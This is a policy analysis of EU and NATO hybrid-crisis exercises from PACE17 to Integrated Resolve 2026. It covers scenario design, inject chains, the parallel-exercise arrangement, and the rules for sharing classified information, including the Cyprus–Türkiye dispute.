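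It is also unclear how much the ministers decided. A Council of the European Union document presents CYBRID as an opportunity for them to test EU crisis procedures. The German government compared it to a workshop to show participants how hard it is to assess a cyber incident politically. The German description seems more accurate, since the ministers had only 90 minutes.

### Storyline A and storyline B

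Storyline A, the cyberattack, continued the events of CYBRID. It was meant to strain the External Action Service's crisis mechanism and to involve member states through three Council committees: the ambassador-level Political and Security Committee, the EU Military Committee and the Politico-Military Group. One objective of the exercise was to have the first two committees discuss possible responses to particular events. An attack on a military operation suited that objective because these committees deal with foreign and defence policy.

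The setting was Operation AIFOS, a fictional EU naval operation against people smugglers that was headquartered in Rome and closely resembled the EU's real Operation Sophia. The operation gave several suspects something to attack or oppose, since MANTICORE WOLF targeted military structures and AGG objected to European forces in the Mediterranean.

The individual events of storyline B, about oil shipping companies, are not public, but these companies suit a storyline meant to activate ARGUS and the IPCR. Trouble at an oil shipper could affect fuel supplies, ports and the company's computers, so several Commission departments would have a reason to get involved, and the External Action Service can't manage a fuel problem inside the EU on its own.

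The overlap between the storylines was important to the design. Because the External Action Service's mechanism was already running, officials in the Commission and the Council would have to join colleagues who had their own view of the crisis. If each storyline had run in a separate week, every institution could have performed well without finding out whether it could work with the others.

Under the instructions, the Hybrid Fusion Cell was to trigger the EU's response, but the German government told parliament in September 2017 that the cell would not take part. The planners wrote the instructions, which are therefore the better guide to what they intended, though the contradiction leaves some doubt about what happened.

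### How false news ties the storylines together

Disinformation ran through the background of both PACE17 storylines, as a social media claim that the EU could not cope, and had no storyline of its own. The claim links the two well because every new incident appears to confirm it, including a stalled naval operation and trouble at an oil shipper that nobody has yet connected. The posts also look more accurate if officials take two days to agree on a statement. Press officers therefore cannot wait for the cyber specialists to finish, and the specialists' delays make the press officers' job harder. The planners also had press staff practise public communication, with a view to coordinating media work with NATO.

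The planners revealed the main connection before play began, though. Players received the instructions in advance and could read in the scenario summary that, according to intelligence reports, the fake news supported the cyberattacks to create distrust and chaos. The summary also listed FROTERRE and its allies as possible culprits. The injects may have contained subtler links, but players did not have to work out whether the attacks and the false stories belonged together. PACE17 could therefore test how officials handled a suspected hybrid campaign much better than whether they would have noticed one.

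### The larger scenario of 2018

The next exercise, EU HEX-ML 18, kept the four subjects of PACE17, which the EEAS described as recognising quickly that a hybrid campaign is targeting the EU, countering cyber threats, managing the consequences, and communicating promptly and consistently. But the planners changed the size of the crisis and how its parts were connected.

For the first two weeks of the exercise, the External Action Service planned a civilian mission and a military mission to help a fictional country outside the EU that had asked for support. Then, from 19 November, officials had to respond to hybrid attacks inside the EU, as Agence Europe reported. Staff could write the mission plans at their own pace, but in the second part they had to respond to injects as they arrived.

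The two crises had a common cause. *A neighbor threatened with stability asks for help… Exercise*, from the specialist defence news site B2, described cyberattacks, health threats, possible energy cuts and fake news that struck several member states almost at once. They looked separate, but all seemed connected to Europe's wish to stabilise the neighbouring country. This link is cleverer than the one in PACE17 because the people planning the mission knew who might want to stop it, while a separate group dealing with gas supplies knew what had gone wrong.

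The Bundestag's *Krisenmanagementübung „Hybrid Exercise Multilayer 18“ der Europäischen Union und der NATO* (2018), a German government reply from that August, lists the scenario's actors and planned targets. The scenario included three fictional North African states, Ropperta, Kronen and Loripa. NEXSTA and both hacking groups returned, and an Anti-Western Group (AWG) replaced AGG. The cyberattacks were to hit gas infrastructure, ports, the EU institutions' computers, and reconnaissance and surveillance equipment. Other events would involve health, terrorism and trouble for EU citizens abroad.

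| | PACE17 | EU HEX-ML 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ministers' guidance from CYBRID | Request for help from a fictional country |
| Main events | Cyberattack; oil shipping companies | Attacks across energy, health, cyber, maritime and other sectors |
| Link between events | False claims that the EU cannot cope | Europe's plan to stabilise the country |
| Member states | Capitals and Council committees, first phase only | Much heavier involvement; could propose their own events |

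Some governments used the chance to propose events, in areas including energy and health. Germany proposed none. This kind of consultation makes a scenario more useful to participants and probably makes them more willing to take part. But it also tells them roughly what to expect, and governments may prefer to rehearse problems they already know how to handle.

Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018), a German group that campaigns against militarisation, objected to the protest group in the scenario. It quoted exercise instructions in which AWG demonstrated in Brussels with slogans such as "NO MORE COLONISATION", took money from Kronen and possibly had the support of a stronger actor. The campaigners feared that officials would learn to treat peace movements as hybrid threats. They are hardly neutral, but their criticism identifies a real fault in the design. In both years, hostile actors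 funded the movement that criticised EU policy. Players who meet no other kind of protester get no practice in telling a foreign operation from ordinary dissent. Planners could easily fix this by adding a second group that says similar things but has no foreign backing.

Later scenarios are harder to study. The Council of the European Union has restricted circulation of its *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (EU IR 26)* (2026), and the scenario's actors and events are not public. The document's title includes the words "Parallel and Coordinated Exercise (PACE)", which confirms that the 2026 edition belongs to the series linked with NATO.

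### An invented chain of injects

The following scenario is invented. A ferry company carries medicine to an island from ports in two EU countries. The planners want to test the start of IPCR information sharing on the basis of a Fusion Cell assessment. Working backwards from that procedure, they need a detail that turns up in the cyber evidence, in the false story and at the scene of physical damage. They choose the company's cargo list.

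| Inject | Who should receive it | What would show that the connection was missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday, 08:00: the ferry company's cargo system stops, and files may have been copied | The national cyber incident team, which tells its counterparts abroad | The team reports the outage but leaves out the copied files |
| 2. Monday, 14:00: posts in two languages show a cargo list and claim that soldiers are taking the island's medicine | Users of the Rapid Alert System in both countries | They study the accounts but never ask the company about the list |
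| 3. Monday, 17:00: a storm cuts the power at another harbour | The national transport authority | Nothing to miss, as the event is unrelated; the error would be to count it as part of the campaign |
| 4. Tuesday, 09:00: somebody damages the loading ramp that the list gives for the next medicine delivery | Police and the transport ministry, then the Fusion Cell through the national contact point | Police record vandalism, and nobody compares the ramp with the list |
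| 5. Tuesday, 11:00: a journalist asks why the posted list contains an unpublished delivery number | The Commission's press office, which alerts CERT-EU and the Fusion Cell | The press office denies the medicine story and does not pass on the number |
| 6. Tuesday, 15:00: the island's national government asks for replacement ships and wants to know who is responsible | The ERCC and the Council presidency | Ships are on their way, but the presidency has separate reports on the outage, the posts and the ramp |

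The directing staff could observe every sign of failure in the last column, mostly by reading the messages on which players copy them, without guessing what anybody was thinking. The storm tests for overconfidence, because an assessment that attributes the storm's effects to the attackers would be wrong even if the people who wrote it had been alert.

The chain also needs a reserve inject. If nobody has made the connection by Tuesday evening, the company could call to confirm that the posted list came from its own computers, so that the exercise can continue to the IPCR decision. The directing staff would have to record that they gave this hint, because finding the link with help is a very different result from finding it unaided.

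### Scripted events or free play

The main design choice is how much of the story to fix in advance. A tight script ensures that the exercise covers what its planners intended. If PACE17's players had dealt with the oil companies quietly inside one department, the IPCR team could have spent the exercise with nothing to do. That would waste a rare chance to practise, because crisis procedures are rarely used at full strength and it takes months to get so many officials into the same exercise. Scripts also make it possible to compare teams, since two teams that receive the same injects in the same order face roughly the same problem.

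The drawback of scripting is that an exercise tends to produce the results its writers expected. Officials in a real crisis call somebody they know in another ministry, misread a message or solve the problem in a way no planner considered. Attackers change course when something fails. If the next inject arrives at 11:00 regardless of what the players did at 10:00, they will soon notice that their decisions have no consequences.

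PACE17 used both methods, starting with EU storylines driven by planned events. The second phase, alongside NATO, was "free play", in which EU staff contacted their NATO counterparts and responded to NATO's events. Even then the freedom was limited, because the directing staff simulated the member states and stood in for part of the senior leadership. If EU officials had made an unexpected proposal, the directing staff would have had to improvise each government's answer. Such play can reveal a new way to get a decision through the bureaucracy, but it is poor evidence that real governments would have agreed to it.

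Planners can also adjust the story during the exercise. Under NATO's directive, the officer directing a military exercise may change the scenario, the event list and the opposing force during play to make sure the exercise meets its objectives. In the EU's MILEX 24 military exercise, the directing staff also prepared, inserted and further developed injects together with outside bodies including the UN, the Red Cross and a European centre on hybrid threats, according to the EEAS's *Wrap-up of the EU Crisis Management Military Exercise 2024* (2024). A reply improvised by a Red Cross specialist is likely to be more believable than one from a staff officer guessing what the Red Cross would do.

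Adjustment can hide failure. Suppose the players miss a clue and the directing staff send progressively plainer ones until somebody activates the right mechanism. A short report could truthfully say that the exercise met its objective without mentioning the extra clues. The EEAS called the 2018 exercise "safe-to-fail", but that is of little use if the directing staff rescue the players every time and nobody records it.

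Starting with a script made sense for procedures as new as the EU Playbook was in 2017, because officials who have never used a mechanism learn little from an exercise in which it might not be activated. Once they know the mechanism, a looser exercise is a better test. Planners fix the opening events and the clues that connect them, let the players choose their own course, and keep a few injects in reserve in case play stops altogether.

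## How NATO and the EU play in parallel

The EU planners who wrote PACE17 controlled only part of the crisis their players would face. NATO was preparing CMX17 at the same time, with its own scenario and aims, and in the second week EU staff would have to respond to events in NATO's scenario.

### What the leader decides

Under the PACE concept, one organisation leads each round, and the other uses some of the leader's events in an exercise with its own aims. A NATO committee endorsed the concept in December 2016, and the EU's Political and Security Committee noted it in February 2017, according to the Council of the EU's PACE17 instructions.

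If NATO leads and its script has saboteurs damage a gas pipeline, its players might consider whether an ally should request consultations under Article 4. The EU could use the same incident to find out which Commission department takes charge when gas runs short in three countries. The two exercises would test different things, but officials on both sides would have a reason to call each other.

The leading organisation supplies the main story and sets the calendar, but has no authority over the other organisation's staff. In 2017 NATO led, but the EU still had its own directing staff and its own official with the power to stop play. The EU's planners had to work around CMX17, so they set their storylines in the same geopolitical environment as NATO's and started six days earlier, which gave them time to finish the EU part before NATO's players began.

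### Why there are two exercises

No public document records NATO or the EU rejecting one combined exercise under a single command, so their reasons for running parallel exercises must be inferred. Their membership lists suggest most of these reasons.

The two organisations have 23 members in common, according to the EU and NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026). That leaves four EU countries outside NATO and nine allies outside the EU, among them the United States, Britain and Türkiye. In a single exercise, American officials would help direct a test of EU procedures, and officials from neutral Austria would rehearse the defence of NATO.

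Control is also a legal and political matter for the EU. The PACE17 instructions committed the planners to "full respect" for the EU's decision-making autonomy, meaning that only its own institutions and members decide what it does. NATO's members are just as protective of their consensus rule. If one headquarters ran the whole exercise, someone would have to decide which organization's procedure took priority when the two conflicted, and governments have never settled that question for real crises.

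A dispute between Türkiye and Cyprus has also limited formal cooperation between NATO and the EU for two decades. Türkiye, which is in NATO but not the EU, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, which is in the EU but not NATO. *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes long-standing tension between the member states and often between the two organisations' staffs.

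Formal contact between the EU and NATO still lags behind contact between their staffs. The two organisations reported three meetings between the EU's Political and Security Committee and the North Atlantic Council from June 2025 to May 2026. Only one was formal, and it dealt with Operation Althea, the EU force in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which operates under a standing agreement with NATO. The other two, on military transport and support for Ukraine, were informal. Officials have given more than 340 briefings to each other's committees since 2016. PACE relies on this staff contact and requires much less involvement from the ambassadors, which is probably why both organisations could accept it.

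### The 2017 timetable

Three exercises fed into one another in the autumn of 2017: the ministers' game in Tallinn, PACE17 and CMX17. The planners split the main EU exercise into two phases, largely because NATO had classified its scenario.

| Dates in 2017 | EU side | NATO side | Contact between EU and NATO players |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 September | Staff begin to receive NATO's background events | CMX17 lead-in starts, with new events daily | None |
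| 7 September | Defence ministers play CYBRID | Lead-in continues | None |
| 23–28 September | Directing staff send out the EU's own background events | Players receive the EU's events too | None |
| 28 September–4 October (phase I) | Staff and member states play the EU storylines | Lead-in continues, with EU events added | None |
| 4–11 October (phase II) | Staff respond to NATO's events; directing staff simulate the member states | Players begin CMX17 with the results of phase I | Direct, between staffs |

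The instructions give the EU's lead-in as 1 to 27 September in one paragraph and 23 to 28 September in another. Both can be right if they refer to different material, since NATO began sending its events to EU as well as NATO players on 1 September, and the EU's own events started on the 23rd. The difference affects any judgement of how quickly the players understood the crisis, because an official who had followed NATO's events from the start had almost four weeks to form a view before play began, while one who saw only the EU's events had five days.

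Phase I was the more political half. National governments and Council committees took part as players, and the organisers asked the governments to react promptly. EU staff played only the storylines about the cyberattack and the oil shippers, from 09:00 to 17:30, but they kept receiving news of NATO's wider crisis to be ready for it on 4 October.

Governments that belonged to both organisations had access to the CMX17 scenario, and the organisers reminded them not to use or mention it in the EU exercise. An official might therefore have learned from NATO's material who was threatening whom, then had to ignore that information in an EU discussion of the same region. In a real crisis, such an official would be one of the best links between the two organisations.

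When CMX17 began on 4 October, the directing staff gave NATO's players the outcome of phase I as a set of new events. If the EU had publicly blamed a foreign government the day before, the allies would have started with that accusation already made and no chance to argue for waiting. EU decisions could therefore affect NATO's exercise without NATO's players having any say in them. NATO's planners also had to write most of their script before they knew what the EU would do, which presumably limited how much the EU results could change the exercise.

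From then on, both staffs received the same classified events and could talk to each other. EU players were now on call from 07:00 to 21:00, including the weekend of 7 and 8 October, so offices that had managed phase I with one person probably needed a rota.

### Real allies and simulated member states

The NATO and EU staffs met only after the EU's governments had left the exercise. In phase II, the directing staff played the roles of the member states, the Council and part of the senior leadership. Secrecy was almost certainly one reason, because NATO had released its scenario to the EU institutions but not to every EU government.

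As a result, one country could appear twice. Poland, for instance, belongs to both organisations. If its officials took part in CMX17, they spoke for Poland on the NATO side, while a member of the directing staff invented Poland's position on the EU side. Nothing ensured that the two positions matched. The real officials might hesitate over a strong statement at NATO while the simulated Poland approved one in Brussels.

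That is a serious gap, because the hardest decisions in a hybrid crisis may depend on both memberships at once. If a cyberattack stopped a port, EU governments could impose sanctions and NATO allies could agree on measures to protect other ports, but a single government could block the decision in either organisation. A government might support the sanctions only if NATO first promised protection, or it might object to a public accusation in one organisation and so delay decisions in both. To test this, an exercise needs the same real government on both sides, facing the same facts at the same time. In PACE17, both sides faced the same facts at the same time, but real governments took part only on NATO's side.

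Phase II was still a fair test of staff cooperation. Officials could find out whether they had the right contacts, whether messages arrived, whether their analysts interpreted an event the same way and whether their press offices were about to contradict each other. The stated aim of PACE17 was to improve cooperation at staff level.

### One scenario for ambassadors and cyber teams

Five years earlier, NATO had tried linking two exercises more closely. Eurasia Review's *NATO To Hold Annual Crisis Management Exercise And Cyber Coalition Exercise* carried the alliance's advance notice. CMX12, held from 12 to 16 November 2012, was for the political level, and Cyber Coalition 12 ran at the same time for specialists who defend computer networks. The exercises shared a fictional scenario in which a growing threat of chemical, biological and radiological attacks coincided with large cyberattacks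 on NATO and its members' infrastructure.

The two groups therefore had reason to depend on each other. If malware disabled the controls of a fictional water plant, the cyber teams could investigate the software while ambassadors considered whether the fault was part of a chemical attack. NATO wanted political decisions to consider advice from both its military authorities and its technical cyber bodies. An ambassador might have to wait for the specialists to reach a finding, or act on one that later proved wrong.

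In PACE17, the handover between the EU and NATO took place on a fixed date and went through the directing staff. The 2012 design allowed for repeated handovers during the same week. It is unclear how many took place, because the notice was published before play began and does not explain how findings would get from one exercise to the other. The directing staff may have passed them on, or supplied prepared findings when the real ones were late.

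Closer links also make an exercise more fragile. If the cyber teams had identified the malware in an hour, the ambassadors might have lost the uncertainty they were supposed to practise handling. If the teams had found nothing, the political players would have had too little to work with.

NATO could use this design because it owned both exercises. It could hold them in the same week, write one scenario for both and clear its own people to read it. Finland and Sweden, then NATO partners, took part in both exercises, and some CMX12 events were set near their territory. The EU's diplomatic service was to contribute actively to CMX12, but the EU's cyber defence staff could only observe Cyber Coalition. The design connected technical specialists with political decision-makers inside one organisation, which is different from connecting two organisations.

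### Integrated Resolve 2024

By 2024 the EU series had become much larger than the 2017 pilot. The Council, the Commission and the External Action Service jointly led Integrated Resolve 2024. The EU's closing announcement, which ThePrint published in an agency version as *EU concludes wide crisis response exercise* (2024), described six months of planning and testing. Most of that time was preparation, since the exercise itself ran from 30 September to 25 October, according to the European Commission's *EU Integrated Resolve 2024 exercise* (2024).

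Actual play took about three of those weeks. According to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Hungary participates in EU-level crisis management exercise* (2024), the first phase ran from 30 September to 11 October. Players planned an EU military operation and coordinated help for citizens caught up in a crisis abroad. The second phase, from 21 to 25 October, involved a series of hybrid attacks and the evacuation of EU citizens from a conflict zone.

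In Hungary, at least, the participants changed along with the subject. Foreign and defence ministry officials and consular staff handled the first phase. In the second, the central administration, police and security services had to respond to injects from the EU's directing staff. Hungary appointed five senior directors for its part, covering defence, the armed forces, foreign affairs, civilian intelligence and EU policy. A country that has to coordinate so many areas will probably have some trouble agreeing on a single position in a real crisis.

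Estonia supplied the most concrete public account of the second phase. The Baltic Times' *EU practices dealing with massive hybrid attacks as part of crisis exercise* (2024) describes a scenario in which hybrid attacks had seriously disrupted electricity and communications. Estonia had a leading role and practised asking for and receiving help under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries send each other equipment and rescue teams. Its players came from nine bodies, including the interior, climate and social affairs ministries, the Health Board and the Rescue Board. The list does not include the defence ministry, although Estonia wanted the EU to take defence risks into account alongside natural disasters.

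Priit Saar, a senior security official in Estonia's Government Office, said that using the mechanism had revealed bottlenecks and "established clarity about who is responsible for what". Saar also said the exercise gave Estonia confidence that help would come quickly. These remarks are consistent only if someone has since removed the bottlenecks, which Saar did not identify. One possible bottleneck is that a country without power and telephones might struggle to request help.

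At EU level, players activated the IPCR and used the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, and the member states' ambassadors held a debate. Hungary held the Council presidency at the time, so it would have decided whether to activate the IPCR fully. The ambassadors' part seems to have been brief. In its minutes, the Council of the EU (2024) listed the exercise as item 10 on a working agenda, after preparations for a meeting of economics ministers. It recorded only that "The Committee held the exercise", not whether the ambassadors agreed on anything. The crowded agenda is realistic, since a real hybrid crisis would also have to compete with other business for the ambassadors' attention.

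Twenty-four of the EU's 27 members took part, four more than in the hybrid phase of 2022. The Baltic Times and ThePrint both name the United States and Norway as outside participants. Accounts differ on whether Canada also took part, and its participation remains unconfirmed. Neither outlet mentions Canada, but their lists are so alike that both probably came from the same official text and should count as one source.

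American and Norwegian participation was a change from 2017, when the EU invited no outside countries or international organisations even to observe its pilot. The public accounts do not describe what the two countries did. Taking full part in the hybrid phase would be very different from helping with the evacuation, where governments often share aircraft and lists of stranded citizens.

### In each other's meetings

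NATO officials joined the IPCR roundtable during Integrated Resolve 2024 and explained how the alliance might respond to the fictional crisis. In March 2025, EU officials from the Commission, the External Action Service and the Council secretariat attended the North Atlantic Council during CMX25, according to the EU and NATO's *Tenth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2025).

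These exchanges went well beyond the 2017 staff contact. In PACE17, a NATO official could tell an EU colleague what the alliance was likely to do, and the colleague would then report it to superiors who were partly simulated. At the 2024 roundtable, people preparing decisions for the EU could hear about NATO's likely actions directly from NATO and ask questions. The Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *NATO to Conduct Crisis Management Exercise (CMX25)* (2025) confirms that contact with EU bodies was a planned part of the CMX25 test, which used a complex civil-military scenario with a strong hybrid element.

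However, a briefing is not a joint decision, and the timing created a new obstacle because the EU held its exercise in October 2024 and NATO held its own in March 2025. When NATO officials described the alliance's possible response at the roundtable, the allies were not deciding on that response in their own exercise. Likewise, EU governments were not debating sanctions when the North Atlantic Council heard from EU officials five months later. The 2017 exercises had overlapped, but the EU's governments were simulated when the staffs met. Real governments took part in both the 2024 and 2025 exercises, but months apart. Neither round required the same government to take one consistent position in both organisations on the same day.

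Holding the exercises at different times has practical advantages. If they ran at once, many capitals would have to staff both, often with the same few crisis specialists. The gap also lets planners use what they learned in the first exercise to prepare the second. The EU and NATO reported that their military staffs held two workshops on exercises during this round, and EU staff joined a NATO table-top exercise on hybrid threats in December 2024, midway between the two main events. A less demanding way to close the gap would be for a few governments that belong to both organisations to take part as members of both for a single day.

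### Integrated Resolve 2026

Both organisations have extended the arrangement two years at a time. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported the extension to 2024 and 2025, and they have since extended it to 2026 and 2027. The new round pairs Integrated Resolve 2026 with CMX27, which is probably the exercise NATO's planners met to discuss in Budapest in November 2025.

The EU spent more than ten months preparing the exercise. The exercise specification, the Council of the EU's *EU Integrated Resolve 2026 (PACE)* (2025), is dated 27 November 2025. According to the Council, the detailed instructions went to the member states' ambassadors for their meeting on 29 May 2026. Play was to run from 19 October to 20 November, a week longer than the whole period set aside in 2024. In a statement on 19 October, reported by The Brussels Times, the Council linked the exercise to the Preparedness Union Strategy, the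 EU's plan for making governments and societies better prepared for emergencies.

The EU and NATO reported that staff from both organisations took part in planning Integrated Resolve 2026 and CMX27. Joint planning could prevent some of the awkwardness of 2017, when EU planners had to attach their storylines to a NATO script. Planners who know early which events both exercises need can place a shared clue in each.

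NATO's Joint Warfare Centre also gave the EU's military staff its "360° Multi-Domain Setting", apparently a ready-made fictional background for military exercises. A shared background saves work and spares players from learning two sets of invented countries. It is unclear whether Integrated Resolve 2026 used the NATO setting.

The heads of the NATO and EU military staffs were due to hold their next conference on 20 November 2026, the last day of Integrated Resolve 2026, with the EU as host, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and NATO deepen military cooperation with new focus on Ukraine aid*. This gave them an early chance to compare views on the exercise. They had discussed training and exercises at their previous meeting. Neither their views on Integrated Resolve 2026 nor how its players performed is publicly known yet.

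## How information moves between organisations with different secrecy rules

Planners can put the same clue into a NATO exercise and an EU one, but officials can discuss it with each other only if they are allowed to read it and have a system that can transmit it. In 2017 both conditions were hard to meet. NATO had classified the CMX17 scenario, including its invented news reports, at levels up to secret, the second-highest of its four. Once EU staff began responding to NATO's events in phase II, all their documents and correspondence became classified. Under the Council of the EU's instructions, those staff needed security clearance and had to meet in secured rooms, and each institution had to find them a secured workspace. Press officers, who would normally see a false story on a phone, had to read the invented ones in a secure room.

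NATO's reasons for classifying the news reports are not public, but some are easy to guess. An invented article can reveal which allies the planners consider vulnerable, or what kind of attack they think would justify a response. If it leaked, readers might also mistake it for real news. Classification mainly hindered the people dealing with disinformation, who need to practise reacting quickly to material that anyone can see. The planners acknowledged the problem and listed the classified news reports among the exercise's artificialities.

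NATO and EU classification levels match. Officials can read a restricted document without security clearance if they need it for their work, have been briefed on the rules and have accepted them in writing. They can keep it in a locked office cupboard. To read confidential and secret documents, they also need clearance, and they must store the documents in a strong room or security container.

### One message from NATO to the Commission

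Suppose that during phase II, NATO's military headquarters concludes that hackers have copied an oil terminal's tanker schedule. It writes a secret assessment that an official in the Commission's energy department needs to read. The example is invented, but the PACE17 instructions and the EU-NATO security rules show roughly how the assessment would travel.

The originator marks the assessment "NATO secret" and adds that it is releasable to the EU, as the Council of the European Union's *Security Standards for the Protection of Classified Information* (2003) requires. The release marking protects the originator's control over who sees the assessment. Without the marking, the assessment stays at NATO until somebody gets permission to release it.

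The assessment then travels over an encrypted link to workstations at the EEAS used by the EU military staff's duty officers and a NATO liaison team. Nobody in the energy department sees it arrive, so it goes no further until a duty officer notices it and works out who needs it.

Next, a person has to move the file from the NATO link to the EEAS's own classified network, because the two have no electronic connection. This air gap prevents an intruder in one network from moving straight into the other. The receiving system must also have security approval for documents at least as secret as this one. But the person may be busy, choose an old draft or forget an attachment, and the author at NATO gets no automatic receipt.

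The planners tried to limit such mistakes by requiring each file name to include the date, classification, author, version and a neutral subject that did not reveal the file's contents. Their example, "Missing_resources", is safe but would not help a duty officer guess that the file was about tankers.

To reach another institution, the assessment goes through a registry, an office that records, stores and distributes classified documents. Staff log anything classified confidential or above when it arrives and when it leaves, so that investigators can trace who held it if it leaks. The Council secretariat is the EU's central registry for NATO documents, but in PACE17 the Commission received classified documents from other institutions through the local registry of its home affairs department. It is unclear whether every exercise message also went through the Council's registry. Either way,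 an assessment about oil tankers would arrive in the home affairs department, which had little use for it, and someone there would have to pass it to the energy official.

The energy official must then have clearance for secret documents and a need to know, meaning that their work requires this particular document. These checks limit how much one careless or disloyal person can reveal, but they can also exclude the person who would understand the assessment best. If the department's tanker specialist has no clearance, a colleague has to read the assessment instead and can't discuss the secret parts with the specialist. The colleague might treat the stolen schedule as a minor detail, while the specialist would have realised that it explained why false posts about an oil spill named the right ships.

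Any reply has to return by the same route. Limited support hours could delay it further. The EEAS's IT help desk was open only from 08:00 to 18:00 on working days, much shorter hours than the players worked in phase II. The communications centre that supported the foreign ministries' network closed at 20:00 on weekdays and had no regular hours on Sundays, though an officer could be there within two hours in an emergency.

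### Seven ways to send a classified file

The exercise relied on systems that the institutions already used, so it tested the connections they would have in a real crisis. Seven of these systems carried classified files or messages:

| Type of system | Main users | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence network provided by NATO | NATO, the EU's military staff and intelligence centre, CERT-EU and two EU military operations | Secret |
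| Link to NATO's military headquarters | EU military duty officers and NATO's liaison team | Secret |
| EEAS internal network | EEAS and the Council's central registry | Secret |
| Network for EU delegations | EEAS headquarters, delegations abroad and five Commission sites | Secret |
| Foreign ministries' network | National foreign ministries, most of their Brussels missions and the three EU institutions | Confidential |
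| Internal network for restricted files | Commission and EEAS | Restricted |
| Encryption for files sent over the internet | Users with compatible certificates, including EU agencies | Restricted |

Secure telephones and a video link to NATO were also available. Getting approval and technical support for a video call normally took less than a day, which is fast enough for a planned meeting but slow for responding to a rumour.

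The cyber specialists at CERT-EU could receive NATO intelligence directly through a network whose listed users did not include the EEAS's strategic communications team, which studied false stories. A NATO report on an intrusion could therefore reach the cyber specialists but not the communications team, unless someone decided that the team needed it too.

EU agencies were not connected to the internal network for restricted files, so they had to encrypt files and send them over the internet. Out-of-date encryption keys could delay this, so the planners told everyone to update theirs before the exercise. Technicians then tested communications in two rounds, first inside Brussels and later with players elsewhere, and checked the identity of the people at the other end. This preparation improves the exercise but makes it less like a sudden crisis, in which an agency might discover an expired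 key only when it needs to send something urgent.

### Requests, copies and traffic counts

These forms, logs and registries slow officials down, but they also leave a record of how officials coordinated. PACE17's planners needed such a record because one of the exercise's objectives was to exchange classified information among the EU institutions and with NATO.

A player who needed more information had to fill in a request-for-information form. The form had fields for a control number, the date and time, a priority, the information wanted, a justification and background. The player could also add comments and specify the classification of the reply. Requests went to the participating institution responsible for the subject.

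Suppose the energy official asks whether the hackers also copied the tankers' cargo lists. The justification might read: "False posts name the correct ships, and we need to know if the attackers have more data." From this, an evaluator can see that the official has connected the cyberattack with the disinformation. The choice of recipient shows who the official thinks is responsible for the matter. The requested classification affects who can use the answer, since the tanker specialist, who has no clearance, could receive a restricted reply but not a secret one.

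The directing staff received a copy of every official electronic message and saved messages in two logbooks, one on an ordinary computer drive and the other on the EEAS's classified network. Each entry recorded the time, message, sender and recipient, with room for remarks. Evaluators could use the logs and the control numbers on the requests to find where delays occurred. If a request left the energy department at 10:00 and reached NATO at 14:30, they would know to examine the transfer. If NATO received it at 10:20 and answered at 16:00, the connection was probably fine and the analysts were slow, busy or unable to get permission to reply.

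The EEAS communications centre also counted exchanges of classified information from the start of play, and afterwards had to analyse the volume and flow of traffic on its systems and report problems and workarounds. A sudden drop at one registry could reveal a bottleneck that no single player had noticed. Analysts would have to read the messages as well as the counts, because heavy traffic could result from either good cooperation or repeated attempts to find the right office.

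The copying rule did not cover telephone calls or corridor conversations. This is a serious gap because EU and NATO officials often rely on informal contact. An official might ring a NATO colleague, learn the answer and write nothing down. Evaluators would see a good decision with no apparent source, or might conclude that the two staffs had not spoken. To capture these exchanges, evaluators would need observers in the room or a short note from players after each call.

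### Keeping NATO's scenario out of the EU play

Governments that took part in both exercises had to keep CMX17 information out of PACE17. Secrecy was probably one reason. In phase I, representatives of all EU governments could meet in the same committees, but NATO had released its scenario only to the EU institutions. A delegate who mentioned a NATO event could have disclosed classified information to a government that had no right to it. The rule also stopped some players from solving the EU's fictional crisis with clues that others did not have.

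The rule would have been hard to enforce. A delegate who knew from CMX17 that a hostile state was moving troops might argue for a stronger EU statement and give a different reason. The directing staff could spot a mention of a NATO event in a written message, but would struggle to tell whether the event had influenced a delegate's judgement. Sending different officials to the two exercises would have helped, but small countries may not have enough crisis specialists.

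### Berlin Plus and the Cyprus dispute

The legal basis for exchanging classified information is an agreement that the EU and NATO signed in Athens on 14 March 2003 (European Union, 2003). NATO (2003) announced that the agreement would allow "full and effective consultations" using such information. The agreement was also a prerequisite for the EU's use of NATO assets, according to Statewatch's *EU cements deal with NATO on exchange of documents*. Operation Althea is the only current operation under the Berlin Plus arrangements, which govern that use.

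Under the agreement, the EU may pass NATO's classified information to NATO members. It may pass it to other EU countries only if they belong to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperation with non-members, and have a valid security agreement with the alliance. Cyprus, which joined the EU a year after the agreement, does not qualify because it is outside the programme, though the text does not name it. NATO can consent to a wider release, but its decisions require consensus, so Türkiye could block it.

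The agreement also limits which EU bodies can receive NATO's classified information. It originally covered the Council and its secretariat, the EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission. After the EU created the European External Action Service (EEAS), an exchange of notes extended the agreement to it, as Statewatch's *Security of information agreement between the EU and NATO* explains. Other bodies, including EU agencies with specialist knowledge, need the originator's consent.

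The agreement does not restrict exchanges to Berlin Plus operations. The political dispute over Cyprus limits them more tightly than the agreement does. Türkiye wants a settlement based on two states. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, called the Republic of Cyprus a "major obstacle" in relations between the EU and Türkiye, according to Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe’s Defence Agenda*. For the Turkish government, sharing NATO secrets with Cyprus would mean treating it as an ordinary partner before the dispute is settled.

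According to Politis, the Cypriot government argues that EU-NATO cooperation should be "inclusive". An arrangement that gives every EU member except Cyprus access to the same information would make Cyprus a second-class member. Cyprus has also tied any opening to Türkiye to clear commitments on the island's future and respect for EU principles. Each government can therefore present its refusal as a defence of its status. *Time to End the EU-NATO Standoff* (Dempsey, 2014) blamed both governments for the lack of progress.

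The dispute may help explain why the directing staff simulated all the EU governments in phase II. If NATO had released its scenario as widely as the agreement allowed, Cyprus would probably have been the only government left out. Simulating every government avoided singling out one country, which would have been hard to reconcile with the EU's commitment to "inclusiveness" in the exercise.

Some restrictions have causes other than Cyprus and Türkiye. *The Union, the Star and the Eagle* (Spatafora, 2026) also mentions NATO members outside the EU that object when the EU moves into areas they regard as NATO's. NATO does not give EU staff the classified parts of its defence planning process, and disputes between member states have blocked formal joint planning. As a result, most cooperation happens through informal contact between staff.

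### What had changed by 2026

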